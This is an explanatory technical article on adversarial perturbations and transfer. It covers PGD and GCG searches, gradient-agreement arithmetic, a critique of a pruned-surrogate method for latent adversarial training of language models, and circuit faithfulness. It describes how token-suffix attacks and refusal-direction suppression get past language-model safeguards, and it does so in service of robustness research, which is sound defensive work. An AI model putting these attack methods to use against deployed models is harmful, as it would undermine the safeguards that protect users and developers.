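# Adversarial perturbations made on a sub-network: transfer to the full model and the cost of the search

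## Adversarial search, sub-networks and transfer

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input or internal state that makes the model err. In the best-known case, a change to a photograph is too faint for a person to notice, but a classifier that recognised the original photograph mislabels the altered one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one of their figures, the classifier labelled every altered picture an ostrich, whatever it showed.

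People search for adversarial perturbations either to find out how badly a model can fail or to train the model to withstand them. Both uses require many passes through the model, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large. Researchers have therefore tried running the search on a network that needs less computation, called the surrogate, and applying the resulting perturbation to the complete network, called the full model. The surrogate is often a piece of the full model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much computation the surrogate saves and how much of the perturbation's effect carries over to the full model.

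### The search and its cost

Let f be the model, x an input, y its correct label, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from y. The search is a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, ε is the size limit, and the bars denote a norm, which is a way of measuring size. The L2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length. The max norm is the largest change to any single entry, so under this norm each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others.

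*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner problem is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that maximises the loss. The outer problem adjusts the model's weights to keep the loss low even at the worst perturbation the attack can find. Latent adversarial training (LAT) has the same structure but adds δ to the hidden state at some layer instead of to the input.

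The standard method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name has stuck although the loss goes up). With a max-norm limit, one step is

x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L))

where x′ is the current perturbed input, α the step size and ∇L the gradient of the loss at x′. A forward pass runs x′ through the network and yields the loss. A backward pass then yields the gradient, which records how fast the loss changes as each entry of the input rises. Every entry moves by α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π pulls back any entry that has left the permitted range. Suppose a pixel started at 0.50 with a limit of 0.03 and now stands at 0.52. Its gradient is positive and the step size is 0.02, so the step takes it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. With an L2 limit the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection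 shrinks δ whenever it has grown longer than ε.

In text, an attacker can only replace one token (a word or piece of a word) with another, so steps of 0.02 are impossible. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) therefore uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, tests a batch of them with further forward passes, and keeps the best.

PGD steps have to run one after another because each gradient is computed at the point the previous step reached. Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes for each input. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levels off after a few steps on two datasets of small images, so attacking a single image takes little computation. Adversarial training takes far more, because each update changes the weights and makes earlier perturbations outdated, so the search has to be repeated for every example in every batch. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), who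 use a pruned language model as a surrogate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight PGD steps take up about two-thirds of the computation in LAT.

### Transfer between separately trained networks

Transfer is the extent to which a perturbation computed on one network also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues found it while checking whether adversarial examples were specific to one training run. They made examples for one classifier of handwritten digits and tested them on others with different layers and settings. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100 units. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors. Examples made for the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate in the larger one. A relatively large fraction of examples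 also fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of images.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an explanation of adversarial examples that most of the arithmetic still relies on. If every input entry of a linear unit moves by ε in the direction of the matching weight's sign, the unit's output rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of entries while each change stays at size ε, so many invisible changes to an image add up to a large change in the output. On this view, networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them, and networks that learn similar weights are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. The fast gradient sign method, which follows from this explanation, is a single PGD step with α = ε and still requires the least computation of the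 attacks in common use.

Most later work on transfer assumes an outside attacker who cannot see the target and trains a surrogate for it. Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that such an attacker cannot tell in advance whether a particular example will transfer. A researcher who uses a surrogate only to save computation is in a much easier position. She has both networks, the surrogate often contains the full model's weights, and she can check whether the perturbation worked with one forward pass through the full model.

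### Two kinds of surrogate

A sub-network is a subset of the full model's units, attention heads or connections, with the rest removed or overwritten. A circuit is a sub-network that, according to the researchers who identified it, carries out one particular behaviour of the full model, such as working out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Researchers have several methods for localisation, which means finding the parts of the model that matter for a behaviour. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its value on another input, and measure how much the behaviour degrades. Attribution scores estimate that effect for all components at once, typically by multiplying each activation by its gradient. With learned masks, researchers attach an adjustable gate to every component and train the gates to close on components the behaviour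 doesn't need.

None of these methods was designed for adversarial search. They usually rank components by their effect on ordinary inputs, but an attack moves the model away from such inputs.

A search on a pruned sub-network still maximises the loss on the final answer, but the sub-network only approximates the full model's computation. The full model's gradient is a sum over all paths from the perturbed quantity to the loss. Pruning deletes the paths that run through removed units and alters the others by changing the activations along them.

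An upstream component is a complete early stage through which all the relevant input must pass, such as the image encoder of a model that answers questions about pictures. It computes its own stage exactly but doesn't produce the final answer, so the search needs a substitute objective, such as pushing the encoder's features as far as possible from their original values. The full model is h(e(x)), where e is the encoder and h is everything after it. By the chain rule, the full gradient is Jᵀr, where J holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the input and r is the gradient of the final loss with respect to the features. The surrogate's gradient is Jᵀq, where q is the gradient of the substitute objective with respect to the features.

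So the two kinds fail differently. A pruned sub-network goes wrong when the missing units carried much of the gradient. An encoder goes wrong when the search moves the features a long way in directions that the later stages ignore. (If the substitute objective is squared distance from the original features, its gradient is zero at the unperturbed input, and the search has to begin from a random nearby point.)

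### How much of the loss increase survives one step

For a small perturbation, the loss of the full model is close to its linear approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g is the full model's gradient and g·δ is the dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this to work out what a surrogate gives away. Under an L2 limit the best perturbation points along g and has length ε, so it raises the loss by ε‖g‖. A search that knows only the surrogate's gradient s points along s instead and raises the loss by ε(g·s)/‖s‖. Dividing the second by the first leaves

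fraction kept, L2 step = (g·s) / (‖g‖‖s‖) = cos(g, s)

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

Under a max-norm limit the best step is ε·sign(g). It raises the loss by ε times g·sign(g), and g·sign(g) is the L1 norm of g, the sum of its absolute values. The surrogate's step is ε·sign(s). In their appendix He and colleagues write the loss from a single such step as the step size times the difference between g·sign(g) and g·sign(s). Put as a ratio, that becomes

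fraction kept, sign step = g·sign(s) / ‖g‖₁

A four-entry example shows how much the measures can differ. Let g = (5, −3, 2, 1) and s = (4, −2, −1, 1).

| Entry | g | s | g × s | g × sign(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 25 | 7 |

The lengths of g and s are √39 and √22, so the cosine is 25 / √(39 × 22), or about 0.85. An L2 step computed on the surrogate therefore keeps about 85% of the achievable increase. The absolute values of g sum to 11, so a sign step keeps 7/11, or about 64%. The surrogate has the wrong sign only in the third entry, and the error there is small, with −1 where the full model has 2. An L2 step moves the third entry only a little because s is small there, so the error has little effect. A sign step moves every entry by the full ε, so it misses the increase available from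 the third entry and causes an equal decrease.

The reverse can also happen. With s = (1, −3, 2, 1), every sign is right and the sign step loses nothing, but the cosine falls to about 0.79. Neither measure depends on the overall length of s, so a surrogate whose gradients are uniformly ten times too small gives the same perturbation as one whose gradients have the right size. Either fraction can also be negative, in which case the surrogate's perturbation lowers the full model's loss.

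*Gradient agreement* is the general term for how closely s matches g. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a fairly direct test of whether it matters in practice, using sixteen pairs of small digit classifiers. Training forced the two networks' input gradients to be parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer success rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and about 17% for the perpendicular ones.

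Transfer also depends on the size of the full model's gradient, because agreement only sets what fraction of the possible increase, ε‖g‖, is kept. If the gradient is very large, a small fraction may be enough to change the answer. This probably helps to explain a result in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which compared five large image classifiers and found the gradients of different models to be almost orthogonal. By the formula, that should rule out transfer, but when images were optimised against one model, the others classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. The distortions were far too large for a linear approximation to be reliable, and images with much smaller distortions transferred poorly. Also, two random directions in a space of 150,000 pixel values have a cosine of around 0.003, so a value that looks like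 zero on a plot may still be far above chance. Attacks aimed at one specific wrong label almost never made the other models give that label.

### Many steps and curved losses

If the loss were exactly linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and ten steps would end at the same point on the edge of the permitted region as one large step. Any difference between one-step and many-step searches therefore comes from curvature, the change in the gradient from point to point.

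Taking more steps on the surrogate can help or hurt transfer. Each step adjusts the search direction to the surrogate's curvature, which helps if the other network curves in a similar way. However, later steps can also exploit curvature that only the surrogate has. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, observed both effects with a single surrogate, the image classifier VGG13. Going from one step to five raised the success rate on its close relative VGG16 from 58.8% to 90.7%, but lowered it from 14.8% to 10.8% on ResNet101, which has a different architecture.

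In the same experiments, five-step perturbations from DenseNet121 fooled VGG13 in 58.7% of cases, while those from VGG13 fooled DenseNet121 in 15.9%. Cosine similarity cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The sign-step fraction differs somewhat by direction (in the worked example, it is 64% from s to g and 75% from g to s), but most of the gap in fooling rates presumably comes from the size of the target's gradients and the shape of the surrogate's loss.

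A surrogate with a rough loss surface is poorly suited to the search because its loss has many narrow peaks. A perturbation at a narrow peak loses its effect if the corresponding peak in the full model is slightly displaced, while one at a broad peak still works. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) reports that a surrogate whose perturbations transferred better also had a flatter loss around them. *TRS* (2021) gives a lower bound on transfer that rises with gradient similarity and loosens as the models become less smooth.

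Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that a surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's can conflict. Perturbations from a surrogate adversarially trained with a small ε transferred better than those from an ordinary network, but with a large ε this advantage disappeared. As ε grew, the surrogate became steadily smoother, which helps transfer, but its gradients became less similar to the target's, which harms it. A change to the surrogate may therefore improve transfer even though it lowers the cosine between the gradients, so the cosine at the clean input is useful only as a diagnostic. Mądry and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that perturbations correlate less with the gradient at the starting point as they grow, and some of the harmful ones point against it.

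Two findings about geometry are more encouraging. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and reached many different maxima, roughly at right angles to one another, with nearly equal loss. A search on a surrogate therefore does not have to find the same perturbation as a search on the full model. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes. For most pairs of models, this distance was smaller than the distance from the input to either boundary. A search that stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the input leaves the perturbed input just past the surrogate's boundary, but a search that uses its whole budget will often cross the full model's boundary as well. Transfer is not guaranteed in general, since the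 paper also constructs a digit-recognition task on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

### Three measurements of transfer

Studies of surrogates report different quantities under similar names, and the numbers do not convert into one another.

*Success on the full model*, the most literal measure, counts the errors the full model makes when the perturbation is applied to it. The usual attack success rate is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires both the surrogate and the target to be right before the attack and wrong after it. The choice of inputs also affects the rate. Katzir and Elovici tested examples on 100 digit classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. The chance of transfer varied much less among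 perturbations of the same image (a standard deviation of 0.02) than across the whole set (0.18), so rates from different test sets are hard to compare. A rate is meaningful only when compared with the result of a direct search on the full model, using the same inputs and the same ε.

*Loss increase on the full model* is a finer measure, because it also registers perturbations that bring the model close to an error without causing one. Demontis and colleagues define transfer this way, as the target's loss on the perturbed input, and the gradient-agreement formulas apply to it. But a large average increase may come from a few inputs on which the model would have failed anyway.

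*Robustness after training* is the least direct of the three. Here the full model is trained on the perturbations, and the researchers then attack the trained model by other means. He and colleagues use the surrogate only to supply hidden-state perturbations during training, and they run every attack in the evaluation against the full model. A low attack success rate, rather than a high one, now favours the surrogate. The rate also depends on both the quality of the perturbations and everything else about the training run, including which weights were free to change. A robust model is evidence that the surrogate's perturbations were useful, but it does not show what share of the achievable loss increase they produced.

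## A pruned language model as surrogate in adversarial training

In July 2026, He and colleagues published a test of a pruned surrogate. They removed a quarter of the neurons in one type of block of a language model, computed hidden-state perturbations on the pruned model, and trained the full model to withstand them. On one task, the trained model resisted attack about as well as a model trained using perturbations computed on the full model. When they removed half the neurons instead, most of the protection disappeared. This is probably the most direct test so far of whether a selection of neurons borrowed from interpretability research can replace the full model in adversarial search. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

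### Latent adversarial training

Call the layers up to the one that LAT perturbs the lower part and the rest the upper part, so that the model's output is upper(lower(x)). Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, set the objective beside that of ordinary adversarial training, and the two differ only in where δ enters:

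adversarial training: minimise over θ the sum of max L(upper(lower(x + δ)), y)

LAT: minimise over θ the sum of max L(upper(lower(x) + δ), y)

Here θ denotes the model's weights, the sum is over the training examples, and each maximum is over perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. He and colleagues add the ordinary loss on the unperturbed example, with equal weight, so that the model stays accurate on clean text while it learns to withstand δ.

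Perturbing hidden states instead of text makes the search much easier for language models, because hidden states are vectors of real numbers and PGD works on them directly. The drawback is that the search can reach hidden states that no text would produce. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they use LAT to protect against failures for which developers have no example input. They don't expect an attacker to edit hidden states.

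In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied LAT to chat models, perturbing four layers at once. One of their baselines was R2D2, which trains a model on adversarial suffixes found with GCG. On Llama-2-7B-chat, R2D2 used over 700 times as many forward and backward passes as their method, which did as well or better on all but one measure. Moving the search from tokens to hidden states had therefore already removed most of the computation, and the pruned surrogate is an attempt to reduce the rest.

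Another way to do that is to drop the search. According to *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, attacks that get past a chat model's safeguards share a mechanism, suppressing one direction in the hidden state, which the paper calls the refusal feature. Ablating that direction approximates the worst-case perturbation, so training can use the ablation instead of an optimised δ. This requires a known single direction that matters for the behaviour. He et al. keep the search but run it on a smaller network.

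### Building and using the surrogate

A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, keeps a hidden state for each token, and every layer adds to that state twice. First, the attention block brings in information from other tokens. Then the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token separately. It expands the state into a wider set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result to the original width. He and colleagues prune only MLP neurons and leave the attention blocks intact, because MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and a neuron can be removed cleanly, together with all its weights.

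To decide which neurons to keep, they compute a score on a small set of clean training examples:

score of neuron j = Σ |a_j · ∂L/∂a_j|

where a_j is the neuron's activation, ∂L/∂a_j is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and the sum runs over all tokens of all the examples. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were silent. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, then setting it to zero changes the loss by about −2 × −0.3 = 0.6. The absolute value stops increases on some tokens from cancelling decreases on others.

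The pruning method ranks the neurons of all layers together and keeps the top 75%, so a single layer can lose far more or far less than a quarter of its neurons. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, the early and middle layers of Pythia-1.4B kept most of their neurons, and the late layers lost the most.

One training step then goes as follows.

1. Run a clean example through the full model, and record the loss and the hidden states at the attack layer.
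2. Copy the current version of the defence into the pruned model.
3. Run eight PGD steps on the pruned model, changing the hidden states of the last 20 tokens only. Each step uses the sign of the gradient.
4. Insert the resulting hidden states into the full model and compute its loss.
5. Update the defence to lower the sum of the two losses.

The defence is a small module that edits the hidden state at one layer, while the language model's own weights stay frozen. It comes from a method called representation fine-tuning (ReFT), and it replaces a hidden state h with

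h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R picks out 64 directions. W and b set new values along them, and everything at right angles to them passes through unchanged. The module has 0.0066% to 0.0203% as many parameters as the full model.

Because the weights are frozen, one pruned copy can serve as the surrogate for the whole training run, provided step 2 keeps its defence module current. In ordinary LAT, each update changes the full model, so a pruned copy would slowly go out of date and the neurons might need new scores. He and colleagues did not combine the surrogate with training of all the weights, so how often it would need rebuilding in that case is an open question.

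### Results beside ordinary LAT

The tasks and the definition of attack success follow *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). The model decides whether a film review is positive in IMDB, whether an email is spam in EnronSpam, and whether a user's entry matches the system password in PasswordMatch, a synthetic task whose prompt contains both. For these tasks, He and colleagues turned three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Pythia-1.4B) into classifiers, trained the defences, and attacked 100 examples per task. Both attacks append ten tokens to the input. GCG improves these tokens over ten rounds, and RandomToken tries up to 500 random suffixes.

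The table gives attack success rates. In the LAT columns, the search ran on the full model and training updated all the weights. "Pruned" means the 25%-pruned surrogate with the ReFT module.

| Model and task | No defence, GCG | LAT, GCG | Pruned, GCG | LAT, RandomToken | Pruned, RandomToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IMDB | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, IMDB | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
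| Pythia-1.4B, IMDB | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-1.4B, EnronSpam | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1.4B, PasswordMatch | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

On IMDB, the lower-compute method protects all three models, but GCG succeeds against it 13 to 19 percentage points more often than against LAT. The result is weakest for Qwen, because random suffixes broke its defence more often than optimised ones did. He et al. suspect that random suffixes exploit a tendency to call negative reviews positive, which GCG doesn't fully expose. Clean accuracy hardly drops anywhere, and the lowest value for the lower-compute method is 0.94.

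On EnronSpam and PasswordMatch, the method that needs less compute did better than LAT against GCG, though both did poorly on PasswordMatch. PasswordMatch prompts have only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token suffix can be nearly as long as the prompt. He and colleagues suggest that hidden-state training in general transfers poorly to suffixes that are so long relative to the prompt. R2D2, which trains directly on GCG suffixes, reduced the PasswordMatch figure to 0.04.

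None of these rows isolates the effect of the surrogate. The pruned-surrogate method differs from LAT in both the network on which the search runs and the number of weights that training can adjust. The searches also used different step types (L2 for LAT, sign for the pruned-surrogate method) and different size limits, and on Qwen they perturbed different layers (8 for LAT, 18 for the pruned-surrogate method). A fair test has to keep the defence fixed and vary only the surrogate. He and colleagues ran that test only on Pythia, so we can't tell how much the pruning reduced robustness in the two larger models.

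### Pruning ratio and choice of neurons

The next table shows GCG success against Pythia-1.4B when the ReFT module stays the same and only the surrogate changes. The second column follows from the fact that MLP blocks hold two-thirds of the parameters.

| MLP neurons pruned | Parameters kept, roughly | IMDB | EnronSpam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 83% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
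| 75% | 50% | 0.95 | not reported |

A high rate here means that the defence was poorly trained, and so that the surrogate was poor. The undefended Pythia classifier had a rate of 0.97 on IMDB, so a surrogate that lowers it only to 0.95 gives almost no protection.

The drop between 25% and 50% is the clearest finding in the paper, and it appears on both tasks. It leaves little room for savings, because a surrogate with two-thirds of the full model's parameters already fails. A surrogate that works keeps three-quarters of the MLP neurons and all the attention, or about five-sixths of the full model, and saves only about 20% of the computation per training step. He and colleagues call their method circuit-guided, but researchers who identify circuits usually claim that a small part of a network is enough for a behaviour, and five-sixths of a model is not a small part. He and colleagues also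 do not test whether the neurons they keep can do the classification without the rest.

The choice of neurons to prune matters as much as the number pruned. With 25% of neurons pruned on IMDB, a random choice gave 0.95, against 0.33 for the activation-times-gradient score. A third rule, which keeps the neurons whose average activation differs most between positive and negative reviews, gave 0.97. This is a natural way to look for neurons that represent sentiment, and versions of it are common in interpretability research. But the rule doesn't use the loss, so it can keep a neuron that responds strongly to sentiment but has little effect on the classifier's answer. Its 0.97 is too close to the 0.95 from random choice, and to the undefended model's 0.97, to show that the rule is any worse than chance.

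He and colleagues attribute their score's advantage to the fact that it leaves the early and middle layers mostly intact, while the activation-difference rule spreads its cuts more widely. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* gives a separate reason to think early layers are important in this kind of model. The hidden states there occupy few dimensions, which favours perturbations that fall outside the range of natural hidden states, and training on such perturbations improves robustness. However, this is a reason to perturb early layers, not direct evidence about which neurons the search needs.

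The search starts from the full model's hidden states at the attack layer, so pruning below that layer has no effect on it. On IMDB, where the attack layer for Pythia was layer 4, a rule that happened to prune only the first few layers would produce a perfect surrogate without choosing well. This can't explain the results of the activation-times-gradient score, which cuts mostly late layers, all of which the search has to go through.

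### From robustness back to transfer

He and colleagues do not report the full model's loss under the surrogate's perturbations or a comparison of the two models' gradients, so they can only infer transfer from how well the trained defence performs. A poor result could also come from a later stage. Even if the perturbations raise the full model's loss as much as possible, the ReFT module may be too small to learn from them, or its resistance to hidden-state perturbations may not carry over to token suffixes.

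In the same set of experiments, cutting the module from 64 directions to 32 on IMDB with Llama raised GCG success from 0.15 to 0.56, with no change to the surrogate. On PasswordMatch, LAT still ended at 0.88 even though it searched on the full model. In the pruning table, these factors are constant within each task, so the jump from 0.33 to 0.89 almost certainly comes from the surrogate.

The EnronSpam result is the most puzzling, because GCG success fell from 0.26 to 0.08 when the search moved to the pruned network. To explain it, He and colleagues propose that pruning removed irrelevant or noisy neurons and so improved transfer. This is hard to accept as stated, because a perturbation computed on the full model doesn't need to transfer, and for a single small step no direction raises that model's loss more than the one given by its own gradient. Over eight steps, a surrogate might find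 a better maximum by luck. It seems at least as likely that the pruned search produced weaker perturbations that the small module could learn to correct, or perturbations that happened to resemble the effect of a token suffix more closely. In either case, robustness after training can improve even if the perturbations transfer less well to the full model.

Chance could also explain the difference between the two IMDB rates. With 100 attacked examples, the 95% interval is about 0.18 to 0.35 for the observed rate of 0.26, and about 0.25 to 0.43 for 0.33. The two rates therefore can't be distinguished, and the data are consistent both with a surrogate that does no worse and with one that does 15 points worse. The fall to 0.08 on EnronSpam is too large for the choice of examples to explain, since the interval for that rate ends at about 0.15.

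These intervals cover only the sampling of examples. Training runs with different random seeds can also produce classifiers of different robustness, but He and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. In related work, Howe and colleagues give the median and range over at least three seeds for their classifiers, and Sheshadri and colleagues give means and standard errors over three seeds for their main results. Three runs at 0% and 25% would show whether the EnronSpam improvement is real.

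The attack in the evaluation is also fairly weak. Howe and colleagues ran GCG for up to 128 rounds and found that its success rises smoothly with computation, against both undefended and adversarially trained models. The evaluation used only ten rounds, near the start of that curve, and two defences that perform similarly there could differ after more rounds. The paper by He and colleagues lists stronger attacks, including ones designed around the defence, as future work.

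A further control would be to train on random hidden-state perturbations of the same size. Casper and colleagues included this control, and in their text-classification experiment LAT did not always beat it. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the protection on IMDB depends on the direction of the perturbations and how much would come from any disturbance. The randomly pruned surrogate partly serves as a substitute. Its perturbations had the same size limit but presumably much worse directions, and the classifier trained on them ended up almost as vulnerable as an undefended one, so direction evidently matters a good deal.

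He and colleagues could have measured the fraction of the loss increase kept in transfer with little extra work. Step 4 of each training iteration already computes the full model's loss at the surrogate's perturbation. If they had also run ordinary PGD on the full model for a few hundred of the same examples, they could have divided the loss increase from the surrogate's perturbation by the increase from PGD. This ratio would also have shown whether the surrogate's perturbations on EnronSpam raised the loss more than the full model's own.

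### A bound on the lost loss increase

He and colleagues support their score with Theorem 3 of their paper, which bounds how much of the loss increase is lost by using the surrogate's gradient in the search. As before, g is the full model's gradient with respect to the hidden state and s is the surrogate's, and η is the step size.

The proof begins with the one-step gap described in the previous section:

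gap ≈ η · (g·sign(g) − g·sign(s))

The next step replaces the signs with a distance. He and colleagues assume that there is a constant c for which

g·sign(g) − g·sign(s) ≤ c‖g − s‖

This assumption is harmless, because c = 2√n always works, where n is the number of entries in the perturbation. Each entry with the wrong sign adds 2|g_i| to the left side, and the sign can only be wrong if the error |g_i − s_i| is at least |g_i|. The left side is therefore at most twice the sum of the errors, which is at most √n‖g − s‖. In the four-entry example from the previous section, the left side is 11 − 7 = 4 and ‖g − s‖ is √11, or about 3.3. A constant of about 1.2 is enough there, compared with the guaranteed value of 2√4 = 4.

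Then the proof expresses the gradient error through the missing neurons. Let J hold the derivatives of the MLP activations with respect to the hidden state, and let r be the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. The gradient that reaches the hidden state through the MLP is Jᵀr. The surrogate lacks the entries of r that belong to pruned neurons, so

‖g − s‖ ≤ ‖J‖ · ‖r_pruned‖

where r_pruned contains only those entries and ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. He and colleagues bound ‖J‖ by the sizes of the weight matrices and a factor that can grow with the number of tokens.

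To bring in the activations, they suppose that every pruned neuron has an activation of at least m in absolute value. Then |r_j| = |a_j r_j| / |a_j| is at most |a_j r_j| / m, and putting the pieces together gives

gap ≤ C · η · M, with M = √(Σ (a_j r_j)²) and C = c‖J‖/m

The sum in M runs over the pruned neurons, so M is the activation-times-gradient mass that pruning removes. Summing over the eight PGD steps bounds the total of the one-step gaps. For a fixed number of pruned neurons, one should therefore remove those with the smallest activation-times-gradient products. Randomly pruning 25% of the neurons removes a quarter of the squared mass on average, so M is roughly half what it would be if every neuron were pruned. M is lower when the pruned neurons are those with the smallest products.

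The theorem agrees with the experiment that random pruning is worse than pruning by the score, but its guarantee is weak even if its assumptions hold. With c = 2√n, it guarantees that the surrogate's step raises the loss only when ‖g − s‖ is less than half of ‖g‖, and often the requirement is stricter. Harmless errors of scale also weaken the guarantee. If s were exactly g/10, the gap would be zero, but ‖g − s‖ would still be 0.9‖g‖.

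### The assumptions behind the bound

Pruning also changes the gradients at the remaining neurons. The proof includes this change as a separate mismatch term, which He and colleagues set to zero as part of what they call "local regularity conditions". This assumption is plausible when pruning removes very little, but it probably fails at 50%. The collapse in robustness at that ratio may well come from the neglected term, in which case the theorem does not explain the paper's most striking result.

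The proof also covers only the MLP block at the attack layer, while the experiments prune all layers using a single ranking. On IMDB, Pythia's attack layer was layer 4, and the score leaves early layers mostly intact. M is therefore likely to be small in the block that the theorem covers. Most of the pruning happens in later blocks, where it enters the theorem only through the mismatch term.

The assumption that the activations of pruned neurons are at least m causes a different problem. The score is a product, so a neuron can rank low because its gradient is small or because it is barely active. Pruning by this score therefore tends to remove weakly active neurons, which the assumption excludes. With thousands of pruned neurons, the smallest activation among them will be close to zero, and since C contains 1/m, the bound becomes too large to be useful.

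Two neurons are enough to show the effect:

| Neuron | Activation a | Gradient r | Product a × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |

The score would prune B first, but B carries fifteen times as much gradient as A. B contributes almost nothing on the unperturbed input, and an attack could raise the loss quickly by activating it. How often pruning removes such a neuron depends on why the low-scoring neurons have small activations. In Pythia's MLP blocks, a neuron whose input is strongly negative has an activation near zero and barely responds to small changes, so pruning it hardly affects the search. A neuron whose input is near zero also has an activation near zero, but it passes on about half of any small change, so pruning it removes gradient that the search could have used.

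He and colleagues compute the scores once, on clean examples, but M in the theorem refers to activations and gradients at each PGD step, after the hidden states have started to move. A neuron like B can have a low score at the start and a large product five steps later. The theorem also compares the two directions from the same point at each step, while two complete searches can move to different points, so the sum of the one-step gaps isn't the difference between their final losses.

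If the missing gradient were the only concern, the third step of the proof would suggest keeping the neurons with the largest |r_j| and ignoring their activations. He and colleagues did not try this simpler rule, which might do worse because it would prune some highly active neurons, and removing them would disturb every later layer. The activation-times-gradient product estimates how much removing a neuron changes the loss, so pruning by it probably keeps the surrogate's forward pass close to the full model's. The score may therefore work mainly because it limits the mismatch that the proof sets to zero.

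## Circuits from interpretability research under worst-case inputs

The surrogate that worked for He and colleagues kept about five-sixths of the full model. Circuits in interpretability research are usually far smaller, so searching on one could in principle save much more computation. But researchers usually test circuits by their average performance, and a circuit with a good average can still make large errors on the inputs that an adversarial search reaches.

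No one seems to have published an experiment in which perturbations are computed on a published circuit and then applied to the full model. Most of the available evidence concerns the narrower question of whether a circuit and the full model still give the same answers on difficult inputs.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

One of the best-studied circuits in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, does this. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. These scores, called logits, are the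 raw values that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 parallel units called attention heads. To find the heads that matter for IOI, Wang and colleagues used a form of ablation they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but replaced the signal from one head to a chosen destination with the signal that head produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the logit difference drops, that connection carries information the task needs. They started with the heads that write directly to the output, then looked for the heads that feed those, and continued back through the layers.

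The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups, three of which carry out the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's mean logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a gap of 0.46. Researchers call this kind of match between a circuit and the full model "faithfulness."

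Faithfulness in this sense compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 3 and 4, and the circuit's are 6 and 1. Both average 3.5, so the circuit counts as perfectly faithful even though it is wrong by 3 on each sentence. Wang and colleagues also scored a circuit with fewer heads. Its average was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but it behaved less like the full model when they removed heads from both.

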